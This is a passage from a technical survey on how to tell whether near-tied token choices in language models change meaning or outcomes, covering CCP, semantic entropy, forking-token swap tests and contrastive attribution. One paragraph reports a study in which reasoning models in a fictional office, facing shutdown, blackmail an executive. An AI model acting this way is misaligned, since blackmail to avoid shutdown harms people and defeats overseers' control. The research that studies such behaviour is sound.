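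The experiments mostly support this distinction. In van den Bosch's tests, the new token was the previous runner-up in 45 of 47 cases. Du and colleagues got the same improvement from recalculating only the top two tokens in FP32 as from recalculating the whole vocabulary. Chu and colleagues compared each token chosen in a batch with the one from a reference run. In four Llama and Qwen models, when the two tokens differed, the reference token was among the batch's top two at least 94% of the time and always among its top three.

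The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the reference token was outside the top 50 in about 10% of disagreements. For a model like that, an investigator should check that the list of top candidates also stays the same when the batch changes.

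## Sorting close alternatives by meaning

A model's scores don't distinguish alternatives that reword a claim from those that change it, because a word scores well if it fits the text before it. Words with opposite or merely related meanings often fit as well as synonyms do.

The same problem comes up in lexical substitution, the task of replacing a word in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. If the original sentence is "The soup was too hot to eat", a model that sees only the context can replace "hot" with "cold" as easily as with "scalding". For "car" in "She parked the car", it may produce the synonym "automobile", but also "van", a sister term (another member of the same category). In *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2020) compared several models on this task and got much better substitutes when they gave the models information about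 the original word as well as the context. A language model scores possible next tokens using only the preceding text, without information about which token will be chosen or how the sentence will continue.

### What the model can be uncertain about

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several words, with examples from biographies.

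- **Claim type:** the model could make different kinds of claim next. After "She graduated in", it might give a year or a field of study.
- **Surface form:** the model could word the same claim in different ways, such as "art" or "painting".
- **Claim:** the model could give different information of the same kind, such as "painting", "acting" or "sculpture" as the field of study.

Only uncertainty about the claim itself suggests that the text may be false. Using a synonym, or mentioning the year first and the subject second, doesn't make a biography less accurate.

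The Oslo step contains all three. " canceled" is another surface form of " cancelled", and " delayed" is another claim about what happened to the flight. " already" leaves the type of claim open, since the sentence could continue with "boarding", "full" or "cancelled".

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues turn this distinction into a score for each word, the claim-conditioned probability (CCP). It estimates how likely the model was to express this meaning, given that it was making this type of claim. The calculation uses a natural language inference model, a separate and usually small model that judges whether one text supports another.

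1. Take the ten most probable words at the position, including the word the model wrote. Words that span several tokens have to be completed first.
2. Substitute each alternative for the written word. Keep the earlier words that belong to the same claim, and leave out everything after the substituted word.
3. Give the inference model the changed text and the original. It returns "entailment" if the changed text implies the original, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise.
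4. Add up the probabilities of the entailing words, which include the written word, and divide by the total for the entailing and contradicting words.

As a formula,

CCP = Σ p(entailing words) / Σ p(entailing and contradicting words).

The division follows from the definition of conditional probability, assuming that each meaning belongs to only one type of claim. The numerator estimates the probability of the meaning, and the denominator estimates the probability of the claim type. Fadeeva and colleagues leave neutral words out of both sums because they take these words to start a different type of claim. In one example, the candidates for the last word were years and "Norway", and the researchers left out "Norway".

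In the Oslo example, suppose the inference model labels " canceled" as entailment, " delayed" as contradiction and " already" as neutral. Leaving aside the minor tokens, the score for " cancelled" is

(0.30 + 0.24) / (0.30 + 0.24 + 0.28) = 0.54 / 0.82 = 0.66.

If all the minor tokens contradicted " cancelled", the score would fall to 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. If the model had written " delayed", the score would be 0.28/0.82 = 0.34.

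The 0.66 means that, under sampling at temperature 1, 66% of the draws that produce one of the three words lead to the claim that the flight was cancelled. Once grouped, the two spellings lead " delayed" by a log-probability gap of ln(0.54/0.28) = 0.66. This is well above the BF16 noise level of 0.375, so rounding is unlikely to reverse the model's preference for cancellation over delay.

Fadeeva and colleagues calculate a claim's uncertainty by multiplying the scores of its words and subtracting the product from 1. A claim with two content words scored 0.66 and 0.90 has an uncertainty of 1 − (0.66 × 0.90), or about 0.41.

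A claim can get a high CCP score even when other claims are also reasonable. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in all ten runs and gave it an average probability of at least 0.998. "Tails" is just as likely with a real coin, but it would barely affect the score, because CCP can only count alternatives that the model scores as probable.

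### Tests on biographies and later benchmarks

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP as a detector of false claims. They had seven models write biographies of 100 well-known people per language and used GPT-4 to split the texts into single claims. To tell true claims from false ones in English, they relied mainly on FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. For the other languages, people labelled a sample of the claims. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a random false claim gets a higher uncertainty than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column has the best of four other scores: the claim's plain probability, perplexity (based on the average log probability of its tokens), the entropy of its tokens, and the model's own answer when asked whether the claim is true.

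| Model | Language | CCP | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | English | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13b | English | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13b | English | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | English | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Yi 6b | Chinese | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13b | Arabic | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Vikhr 7b | Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 |

CCP scores highest in every row, but only narrowly for Yi and GPT-4, and a score of 0.56 is not much better than guessing. The OpenAI models were at a disadvantage because the company's interface returned only five alternatives per token at the time. Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered the score by 0.02 in a test on Vicuna's English biographies. On 100 English claims that people had labelled, CCP scored 0.78 and FactScore itself 0.72, but 100 claims are too few to show that CCP is better than FactScore, which has access to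 Wikipedia.

CCP has mostly helped in later benchmarks, though by varying amounts. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), from a group that includes Fadeeva, repeated the biography test with automatic labels. CCP led in English, Arabic and Russian and tied in Chinese. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20,751 claims from short factual answers in English, French, Spanish and German. CCP again came first, scoring 0.772 against 0.732 for the probability of the written tokens. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true claims, it caught 48% of the false ones.

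*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three older open models. CCP offered one of the best combinations of accuracy and consistency, but it ranked answers much like the plain probability of the whole answer (correlation of at least 0.78). Sorting the alternatives by meaning changes the score at steps like the Oslo one, and many answers may contain few such steps.

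Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable result in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, where they looked for false names, dates and other short phrases in biographies by ChatGPT. CCP scored 0.57, the same as plain token probability. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, it flagged nearly everything. However, Yeh and colleagues took the probabilities from Llama3-8B and other models that hadn't written the biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues had already objected to this design, because one model's close alternatives don't show what another model nearly wrote.

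All of these studies measure whether CCP finds false statements. The labels matter more than the final score for explaining a word choice. Good fact-checking results are only indirect evidence that the labels are right. Fadeeva and colleagues got the same 0.66 for Vicuna with an inference model of 22 million parameters as with one of 350 million, but the test may be too coarse to reveal differences in labelling.

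### When rewordings split the probability

Adding up the probabilities of rewordings can also change which meaning is most probable. Suppose the Oslo probabilities were 0.27 for " cancelled", 0.27 for " canceled" and 0.28 for " delayed". A greedy decoder would write " delayed", although the two spellings of "cancelled" have a combined probability of 0.54, almost twice as much. Someone who looked only at the winning token would wrongly conclude that the model gave delay the higher probability.

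Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions where the model picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model also gives probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing as "whirlpool bath" but isn't an option. This can leave the right answer, "whirlpool bath", with a lower probability than "puddle", so the model picks the wrong one.

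Their remedy divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short, generic prompt. This measures how much the question raised the answer's probability, so a rare phrase no longer scores lower merely because it is rare. However, it doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In the altered Oslo example, the correction would help the spelling that is rarer in general, but an investigator would still have to add the two spellings' probabilities to see how strongly the model favoured cancellation.

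### Grouping whole answers

CCP sorts the alternatives at one position, while semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), sorts complete answers. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris", which have different token probabilities, though the difference doesn't reflect uncertainty about the capital.

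The method samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them in pairs with an inference model. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The probability of a group is the sum of its answers' probabilities. Semantic entropy applies the usual entropy formula to these groups instead of to tokens, so it is zero if all the answers mean the same. If a service returns only text, an investigator can use each group's share of the samples in place of its probability.

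At the Oslo step, whole answers show which meaning follows " already". Suppose 60% of its continuations become "already cancelled", in either spelling, and the rest become "already delayed". Cancellation then has a probability of 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, and delay has 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32. If nothing else in the answers differs, and both sets are rescaled to sum to one, grouping lowers the entropy from 1.32 for the four named tokens to 0.65 for the two meanings.

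For questions with a definite answer, sorting close alternatives by meaning can show that the choice between them doesn't change what the answer means. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which four tokens remained in contention to begin the answer. Five fine-tuned versions of the model all classified the five candidate answers, which included "special food" and "special holiday meals", as having the same meaning.

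Semantic entropy is less useful for explaining one word in a longer text, because it doesn't score individual tokens and it counts every difference in meaning between answers. Two accurate biographies may fall into separate groups because they make different claims, one about the person's childhood and the other about their career. Even so, semantic entropy often predicts the quality of a long answer better than claim-conditioned probability (CCP) does. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, semantic entropy scored 0.68 and CCP 0.50 on answers of 139 to 210 characters. On answers of 3 to 6 characters, semantic entropy scored 0.45 and CCP 0.63.

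Grouping also depends on choices with no single right answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares seven ways of assigning confidence to groups of answers, because a distribution over meanings can be defined in more than one way. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the inference model with distances between embeddings, the vectors that represent each answer.

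### Grouping tokens in advance

Embeddings can also sort the candidates for the next token. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) divide a model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. The clustering is needed only once per model and took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes. At each step, they add up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster as the token the model wrote, so " TV" and " television" count together. They also include any token that matches the start of the text the model wrote from that point on, ignoring capitals and spaces, so "tele" counts if the model wrote "television".

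The method worked about as well as CCP on three sets of factual questions and cut the added computing time by 98% on average. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scored between 0.767 and 0.827 across six models, compared with 0.761 to 0.830 for CCP and 0.731 to 0.785 for the plain probability of the answer.

Speed matters if someone wants to sort alternatives at every step of a long text, and estimates of how long CCP takes vary widely. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it added 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, while Dentan and colleagues found that it took 124% as long as writing the answers.

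The clusters capture meaning less precisely than the question-answering results suggest. In Llama-3-8B, one cluster contains " cold", " chilly" and " chilling", which have similar meanings in a weather report but not in a film review. Another contains " Buy" and " Bought", which differ in tense. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters ignore context and can mix different senses of a word, though they expect the model to assign a very low probability to senses that don't fit. They leave numerals out of the clusters because numbers with similar vectors aren't equal.

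The method also doesn't treat neutral words separately. If the two spellings share a cluster, " cancelled" gets a score of 0.54 at the Oslo step, because " already" counts against it just as " delayed" does. The method can suggest rewordings quickly, but it can't distinguish a rival claim from a word that leaves the claim open.

### How the labels go wrong

One wrong label can change the picture completely. The table shows the CCP of " cancelled" if the inference model labels one alternative differently.

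| Changed label | CCP of " cancelled" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.66 |
| " delayed" is neutral | 1.00 |
| " canceled" is neutral | 0.52 |
| " canceled" is a contradiction | 0.37 |
| " already" is a contradiction | 0.59 |
| " already" is entailment | 0.70 |

Labelling " delayed" as neutral would be a reasonable mistake. A departure board shows a flight as either delayed or cancelled, but an airline can delay a flight at noon and cancel it at six. The inference model has to predict whether the two texts describe the same moment. If it predicts that they don't, the only serious alternative is no longer counted and the language model looks certain. Label quality also depends on the language. Dentan and colleagues found that detection was weaker outside English, which they attribute to inference models working best in English.

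Inference models normally learn from complete sentences, so unfinished ones make the task harder. CCP cuts the text off after the substituted word, and the inference model may have to compare "the flight to Oslo was already" with "the flight to Oslo was cancelled". Including more text before the word doesn't solve this. With Vicuna, Fadeeva and colleagues got 0.66 using the earlier words of the same claim, 0.64 using the two words alone, and 0.59 using the whole sentence up to that point, because the inference model labelled too many pairs as entailment when they shared so much text. Dentan and colleagues instead included eight tokens on each side of the word, because many of their claims made no sense alone. The later tokens give the inference model more context, but the language model wrote them to follow the original word, so a good alternative may look wrong in front of them.

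Entailment can also hold in only one direction, and CCP checks only whether the changed text implies the original. Suppose the model gives " disrupted" 0.40, " cancelled" 0.30 and " unaffected" 0.30. A cancelled flight is disrupted, so if the model writes " disrupted", " cancelled" counts as the same meaning and the score is 0.70. But a disrupted flight need not be cancelled. If the model writes " cancelled", " disrupted" is a weaker but compatible claim, so CCP treats it as neutral and leaves it out, and the score is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

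Checking whether each answer implies the other, as semantic entropy does, separates true rewordings from words that are only more general or more specific, if the judgements are sound. In the special food example, all special holiday meals are special food, but not all special food is a holiday meal. Treating the two answers as equivalent hides the fact that one is more specific.

Fadeeva and colleagues give function words such as "the" and "of" a fixed score of 1, which raised their result for Vicuna from 0.63 to 0.66. The standard list they use to identify these words, from the software package NLTK, includes "not", "before" and "after". If a model gives "was not cancelled" and "was definitely cancelled" almost equal probability and writes "not", CCP records no uncertainty at that word, even though "not" reverses the claim.

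These problems are manageable for a single word choice. An investigator can complete each candidate sentence, check entailment in both directions and read the few pairs that matter. Two sentences that entail each other are rewordings, and two that contradict each other are rival claims. The investigator can't sort a word like " already" until the model has continued the sentence.

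## Testing whether a swap changes what follows

The direct way to test whether a swap changes what follows is to insert the alternative and let the model continue. Sorting alternatives by meaning compares sentences but doesn't show what the model would have written next. An alternative that only rewords the sentence can change the later text, and one that makes a different claim can lead to the same ending as the original word.

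Two tokens are interchangeable if swapping one for the other changes a chosen outcome of the text by no more than a set tolerance. An investigator can test any pair of tokens this way if they can supply the start of the text and have the model continue it.

### The swap-and-continue test

1. Choose an outcome and a tolerance before looking at any results.
2. Keep the text before the word exactly as it is and add one of the candidates.
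3. Have the model continue the text many times, sampling at its usual settings.
4. Sort the continuations by outcome and calculate each outcome's share. Count every continuation equally, because sampling already produces likely continuations more often.
5. Do the same for the other candidates.
6. Measure the distance between the shares for the chosen token and the shares for each alternative.

A common measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tokens' outcome shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and about 1.41 when one token always leads to one outcome and the other token always leads to another. Another measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 to 1.

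In the Oslo example, suppose the outcome is whether the passengers rebook or wait. The shares are invented.

| Forced token | Rebooked | Waited | L2 distance from " cancelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cancelled" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| " canceled" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| " already" | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| " delayed" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, only " canceled" is interchangeable with " cancelled". The rebooking share for " already" is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62, using the earlier 60:40 split between "already cancelled" and "already delayed". The test can therefore classify " already", which entailment labels did not.

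The shares also show how much this one word affects what follows. Weighting the four rows by the tokens' probabilities gives rebooking a share of 0.65 before the decoder picks a token, compared with 0.90 once it has picked " cancelled".

### The outcome and the distance ahead

Two words can be interchangeable for one outcome but not for another, so it makes no sense to call them interchangeable without naming the outcome. If the outcome is whether the plane leaves on time, " cancelled" and " delayed" may well be interchangeable, because it doesn't leave on time in either case. If the outcome is whether the rest of the text uses American spelling, " cancelled" and " canceled" probably aren't, because one American spelling makes others more likely.

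The result can also depend on how far ahead the investigator looks. In the sentence after " delayed", most passengers wait. A few paragraphs later, the airline may cancel the flight, so the passengers rebook after all and the difference shrinks. A difference can also grow if a minor detail becomes important later in the story.

A text can recover from a swap. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) forced Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, to begin an answer by saying that the capital of France is Berlin. The model continued with "just kidding, it's actually Paris". If only the final answer is compared, "Berlin" and "Paris" count as interchangeable here, even though the "Berlin" text contains a false statement and a strange joke. It is safer to record both what the sentence itself claims and how the text ends.

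### How many continuations are enough

Thirty continuations per word are enough to distinguish " cancelled" from " delayed", but far too few to show that the two spellings of "cancelled" are interchangeable. Even two batches of 30 continuations from the same word, with a true rebooking share of 0.90, would be an L2 distance of about 0.09 apart on average, three times the true distance between the spellings.

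A small sample that shows no clear difference is therefore weak evidence that the words are interchangeable. The investigator needs enough continuations to rule out a difference larger than the tolerance. In this example, the tolerance is an L2 distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a difference of 0.07 in the rebooking share. With 300 continuations per word and an observed difference of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, only just within the tolerance.

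Testing all four words this way takes 1,200 continuations, or 120,000 tokens if each continuation has 100. That is manageable for one word, but repeating it at every step of a long answer soon requires a lot of computation.

### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed this test in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and applied it to whole texts. They call a token a forking token if swapping it for another probable token leads to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write answers to 30 prompts from each of seven tasks. At every position, they forced up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. Analyzing each text took about a million tokens and cost about $2, and the whole study cost about $500.

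They looked for forks using change points and the survival rate. A change point is a position in the model's text where the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly. The survival rate is the chance that sampling reaches the end of the text without drawing a token that moves this distribution by more than a set L2 distance, here 0.6. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 means that each answer's share changes by 0.42.

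| Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (track whether a coin is heads up) | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze (write a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
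| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |

The LastLetter figure is less dramatic than it looks because in many of those texts the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the answer, then collapsed, as expected. CoinFlip shows why the two columns can disagree. An alternative with a probability of 5% that reverses the answer barely moves the overall distribution at its step, so it creates no change point, but many such alternatives along a text still lower the text's survival rate. Across all the texts, Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures.

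Some of the forks are easy to understand. One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the start most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. After the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", as the 34th token, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong actress. Forcing "Robin" at that position led to a very different distribution of answers.

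In a physics question that asked for an acceleration, the model gave "9" a 54% probability as the first digit of its answer and "8" a 29% probability. It wrote 9.8 m/s², the familiar figure for gravity on Earth, although its equation in the previous sentence worked out to 8.9, the correct answer. The logits of the two digits differ by 0.62, so an analyst who collected only tokens within 0.5 of the top logit would have missed "8".

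Other forks occur where few readers would look. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the most common final answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed the words "weekly consumption", and $504 if "by" followed them. The correct answer was 21, so both continuations usually led to a wrong answer, but the choice of token changed which wrong answer was most common. An analyst who sorted the two tokens by meaning would probably have dismissed the difference as phrasing.

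Bigelow and colleagues found only a slight correlation between the probability of the written token and the chance that its position was a change point, so probability was little help in finding the forks. The correlation was positive, which suggests the forks weren't mainly places where the model had written something unlikely. Many of the alternatives they tested weren't close in probability to the top token, since a token with 5% qualified even when the top token had 90%.

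The paper describes weighting each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already favours likely continuations, so applying the weights as described would count probability twice and let a few continuations dominate the shares.

### The survival formula

The paper also contains what looks like a mistake in the formula for the survival rate. The hazard h at a step is the total probability of the tokens that would change the outcome by more than the threshold. The printed formula is

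S = 1 − ∏ h,

where ∏ means that the hazards of all the steps so far are multiplied together. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the standard version for separate time steps,

S = ∏ (1 − h).

At the Oslo step, with a threshold of 0.6, only " delayed" counts as a fork, so the hazard is 0.28. If a later step has a hazard of 0.05, the standard formula gives the chance of passing both steps as 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.68, while the printed formula gives 1 − 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.99. Worse, the printed formula's result never falls as the text gets longer, and a single step with a hazard of 0 sets it to exactly 1.

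The conference version, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2025), has the same formula. But the graphs in both versions show survival falling along the text, and the printed formula could hardly produce averages as low as 0.13, so the calculation itself was probably right. If so, an average of 0.13 on MMLU means that sampling had, on average, an 87% chance of drawing at least one token that would have substantially changed the answer distribution.

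### Repeats on newer models

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and 30 continuations leave a lot of noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per alternative on 100 MMLU questions. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, at the start of every sentence. The data came to 1.77 billion tokens.

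Most of the small jumps turned out to be sampling noise. When the researchers raised the number of continuations to 1,000 on two questions, the distribution of answers became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The noise fell in proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as chance alone would predict, so halving the noise takes four times as many continuations. The remaining forks are evidence that forking tokens exist, but any single small jump in the earlier data may be noise. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had found that 10 to 20 continuations gave similar counts of change points to 30, which offers some reassurance about the total counts but not about individual tokens.

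To save money, *Forking Fast* also proposes a statistical model that pools the results of neighbouring positions between forks. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, using the model worked as well as collecting 3.3 times as many continuations. But it did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, where someone investigating a single word needs it most. At these forks, the distribution moved by more than 0.20 in total variation between neighbouring positions. Testing only every sixteenth token missed the forks almost entirely.

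The experiment used multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. It tested the reasoning model only between sentences, so it doesn't show how often a swap in the middle of a sentence changes that model's answer.

### How often a different token is harmless

Two projects that aim to make models faster provide larger counts. Both use a small model to write most of the text, so their designers needed to know which of its differences from a large model matter.

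In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 7.6 million tokens of text by R1-32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and checked what the much smaller R1-1.5B would have written at each position. Where the two differed, they inserted the small model's token and had the large model finish the sentence. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compared this sentence with the original and judged whether its meaning, logic or conclusion had changed. The labelling took 2.3 days on eight A800 GPUs.

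| Type of text | First choices differed | Difference changed the reasoning | Harmless share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8% | 2.8% | 58% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% | 54% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% | 52% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 54% |

A typical harmless difference is "Let's" versus "Let us". A small test also supported the labels. On 17 competition problems that the large model had solved, it replaced only the tokens labelled as harmful, and the combined text reached the right answer on 16.

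The 54% figure comes from comparing two models' first choices, so it doesn't measure how many close alternatives are harmless. The small model's first choice may be far down the large model's list, and the count leaves out every position where both models agreed on the top token, even if the runner-up was almost tied. Each token was also judged on one continuation, only up to the end of the sentence, so an opening bracket that changes the final answer several sentences later could be counted as harmless.

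Bachmann and colleagues found an even larger number of harmless differences. In speculative decoding, the large model normally rejects a drafted token that differs from its own choice. When GPT-4o drafted answers and Llama-3.1-405B accepted only tokens that matched its top choice, Llama accepted only about two tokens before the first rejection, although the answers were good. The researchers then trained a small add-on to judge whether each token was correct, using 500 questions that each had a right and a wrong answer. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B drafting, the add-on raised the average accepted run from 6.3 tokens to 19.7, and accuracy on standard tests stayed almost the same.

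They also tried a simpler rule that accepts any drafted token among the large model's top few. This lost most of the large model's advantage, and even with the top five, accuracy was hardly better than the small model's alone. A high rank therefore doesn't make a token interchangeable with the first choice. But the fifth-ranked token often scores far below the first, so the result doesn't show how often tokens with nearly equal scores are interchangeable. When the add-on's training data had no coding examples, accuracy on a coding test fell from 86.6% to 80.4%.

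### Entropy as a shortcut

Testing swaps takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signs of a fork that take less to measure, most often entropy. Wang and colleagues, who regard high-entropy tokens as forks, tested how much these tokens matter in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked as well as training on all of them, and sometimes better.

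This shows that those tokens matter for learning, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether swapping any one of them would change the answer. In R2R, the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at tokens that changed the reasoning as at the others. But the others include the roughly 89% of positions where both models chose the same token, and the small model was probably confident at many of those. The comparison therefore doesn't separate whether the models disagree from whether the disagreement matters.

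Other methods often pick out forks that look minor, but even a minus sign can change everything after it. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches off from a model's greedy answer at selected points. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most common branching tokens were variables, digits and symbols such as "=" and "−". In one year's problems, 83% of the branching points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

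*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from GSM8K in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ranked a comma, a full stop or "The" first and then left out part of the problem, such as the host of a birthday party. When the researchers weakened a component that favours frequent words, the model chose a token it had previously ranked second or third, included the missing quantity and got the right answer. The paper acknowledges that these are illustrations. They don't isolate the effect of the swap, because weakening the component also affected later tokens. Forcing the same token in the unmodified model might not have corrected the answer.

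### Swapping whole sentences

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes testing every token impractical. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled whole sentences. They used 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten maths problems. They sampled 100 continuations per sentence, or up to about 288,000 in total.

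For each sentence, the researchers compared the model's final answers when it kept the sentence with its answers when it wrote something else instead. They left out replacements that meant nearly the same, since those provide little evidence about whether the content mattered. In a study of word choice, this filter would remove the cases of interest, where a rewording changes the answer in a way that meaning alone can't reveal.

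The study also shows that a sentence's measured effect depends heavily on how far the model continues before answering. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. When the model could continue freely, that sentence sharply increased its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately, the sentence appeared to have no such effect, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Across all the texts, calculations looked most important when the model answered immediately, while planning and second thoughts looked more important when it continued freely.

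In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found another way a swap can mislead. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional office where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each model, they used 20 texts that ended in blackmail and again sampled 100 continuations per sentence. The content of a removed sentence often came back later in different words, so a single swap can appear to have no effect even when the content matters. To correct for this, they resampled until the content no longer came back, then measured the change in outcome. By this measure, plans had larger effects, while statements about self-preservation had almost none.

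The same thing can happen in the Oslo text. If the model continues after " delayed" with "and an hour later the airline called it off", the claim that the flight was cancelled returns, and the passengers rebook. An investigator who wants to know whether the claim matters, and not just the word, has to separate the continuations where the claim returns from those where it doesn't.

Replacements that the model would plausibly write itself also gave clearer results than text from elsewhere. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, 24.5% had no visible effect on the surrounding text. When they instead used sentences with similar meanings sampled from the model at the same point, only 11.4% had no visible effect, and the effects on the final decision were larger. Close alternatives are plausible by definition, since the model gave them nearly as much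 probability as the word it wrote. Forcing a very unlikely word, such as " purple" after "the flight to Oslo was", would mostly test how the model recovers from nonsense.

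## Tracing a preference between two tokens to the input

Swapping tokens shows how a choice affects the text that follows. An investigator can use attribution to trace the choice from the scores back to the input. For close alternatives, the output to explain is the logit gap between the target and the foil, but the methods are easier to follow when first explained for a single logit.

### Explaining a single score

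Erasure is the simplest method. The investigator removes one input token, runs the model again and records how far the target's logit falls. This takes one extra run for every input token.

Gradient methods also estimate an input token's influence, but without removing the token. A model represents each input token as a vector, and the gradient measures how quickly the target's logit changes with each number in that vector. Gradient norm sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which shows how sensitive the logit is to the token but not whether the token raises or lowers it. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, entry by entry, and sums the products, so its score can be positive or negative.

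Scores like these often rank the token just before the output highest. For example, when GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", "from" scored highest. A single score combines evidence from grammar, tense and meaning, and grammar often contributes the most.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out another drawback of raw logits, which is that adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If removing a word lowers every logit by 2, erasure gives that word a score of 2 even though the model's predictions don't change. The paper therefore explains either a logit difference or the target's logit minus the average over the vocabulary.

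### Subtracting the foil's score

Yin and Neubig made all three methods contrastive by replacing the target's logit with the logit gap. In the table, z(t) and z(f) are the logits of the target and the foil, x(i) is the vector of input token i, ∇ is the gradient with respect to that vector, and z₋ᵢ is a logit computed without token i.

| Method | Score for the target alone | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
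| Gradient norm | ‖∇z(t)‖₁ | ‖∇(z(t) − z(f))‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇z(t) · x(i) | ∇(z(t) − z(f)) · x(i) |
| Erasure | z(t) − z₋ᵢ(t) | [z(t) − z₋ᵢ(t)] − [z(f) − z₋ᵢ(f)] |

Rearranging the contrastive erasure score gives

[z(t) − z(f)] − [z₋ᵢ(t) − z₋ᵢ(f)],

which is the gap with the full input minus the gap without token i.

The model's last step shows what cancels. With h for the context's vector, and u(a) and b(a) for the vector and constant of token a, its logit is h · u(a) + b(a). The gap is therefore

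z(t) − z(f) = h · (u(t) − u(f)) + b(t) − b(f).

Anything in the context that raises both logits equally cancels out of the difference between them. "Barking" and "crying" are both "-ing" verbs, so most of the effect of "from" should cancel, leaving the effect of "dog". If the foil is "walking" instead, more of the effect of "dog" cancels and the effect of "stop" remains. Adding the same amount to every logit in the vocabulary doesn't change the difference either, so logits and log probabilities give the same contrastive score.

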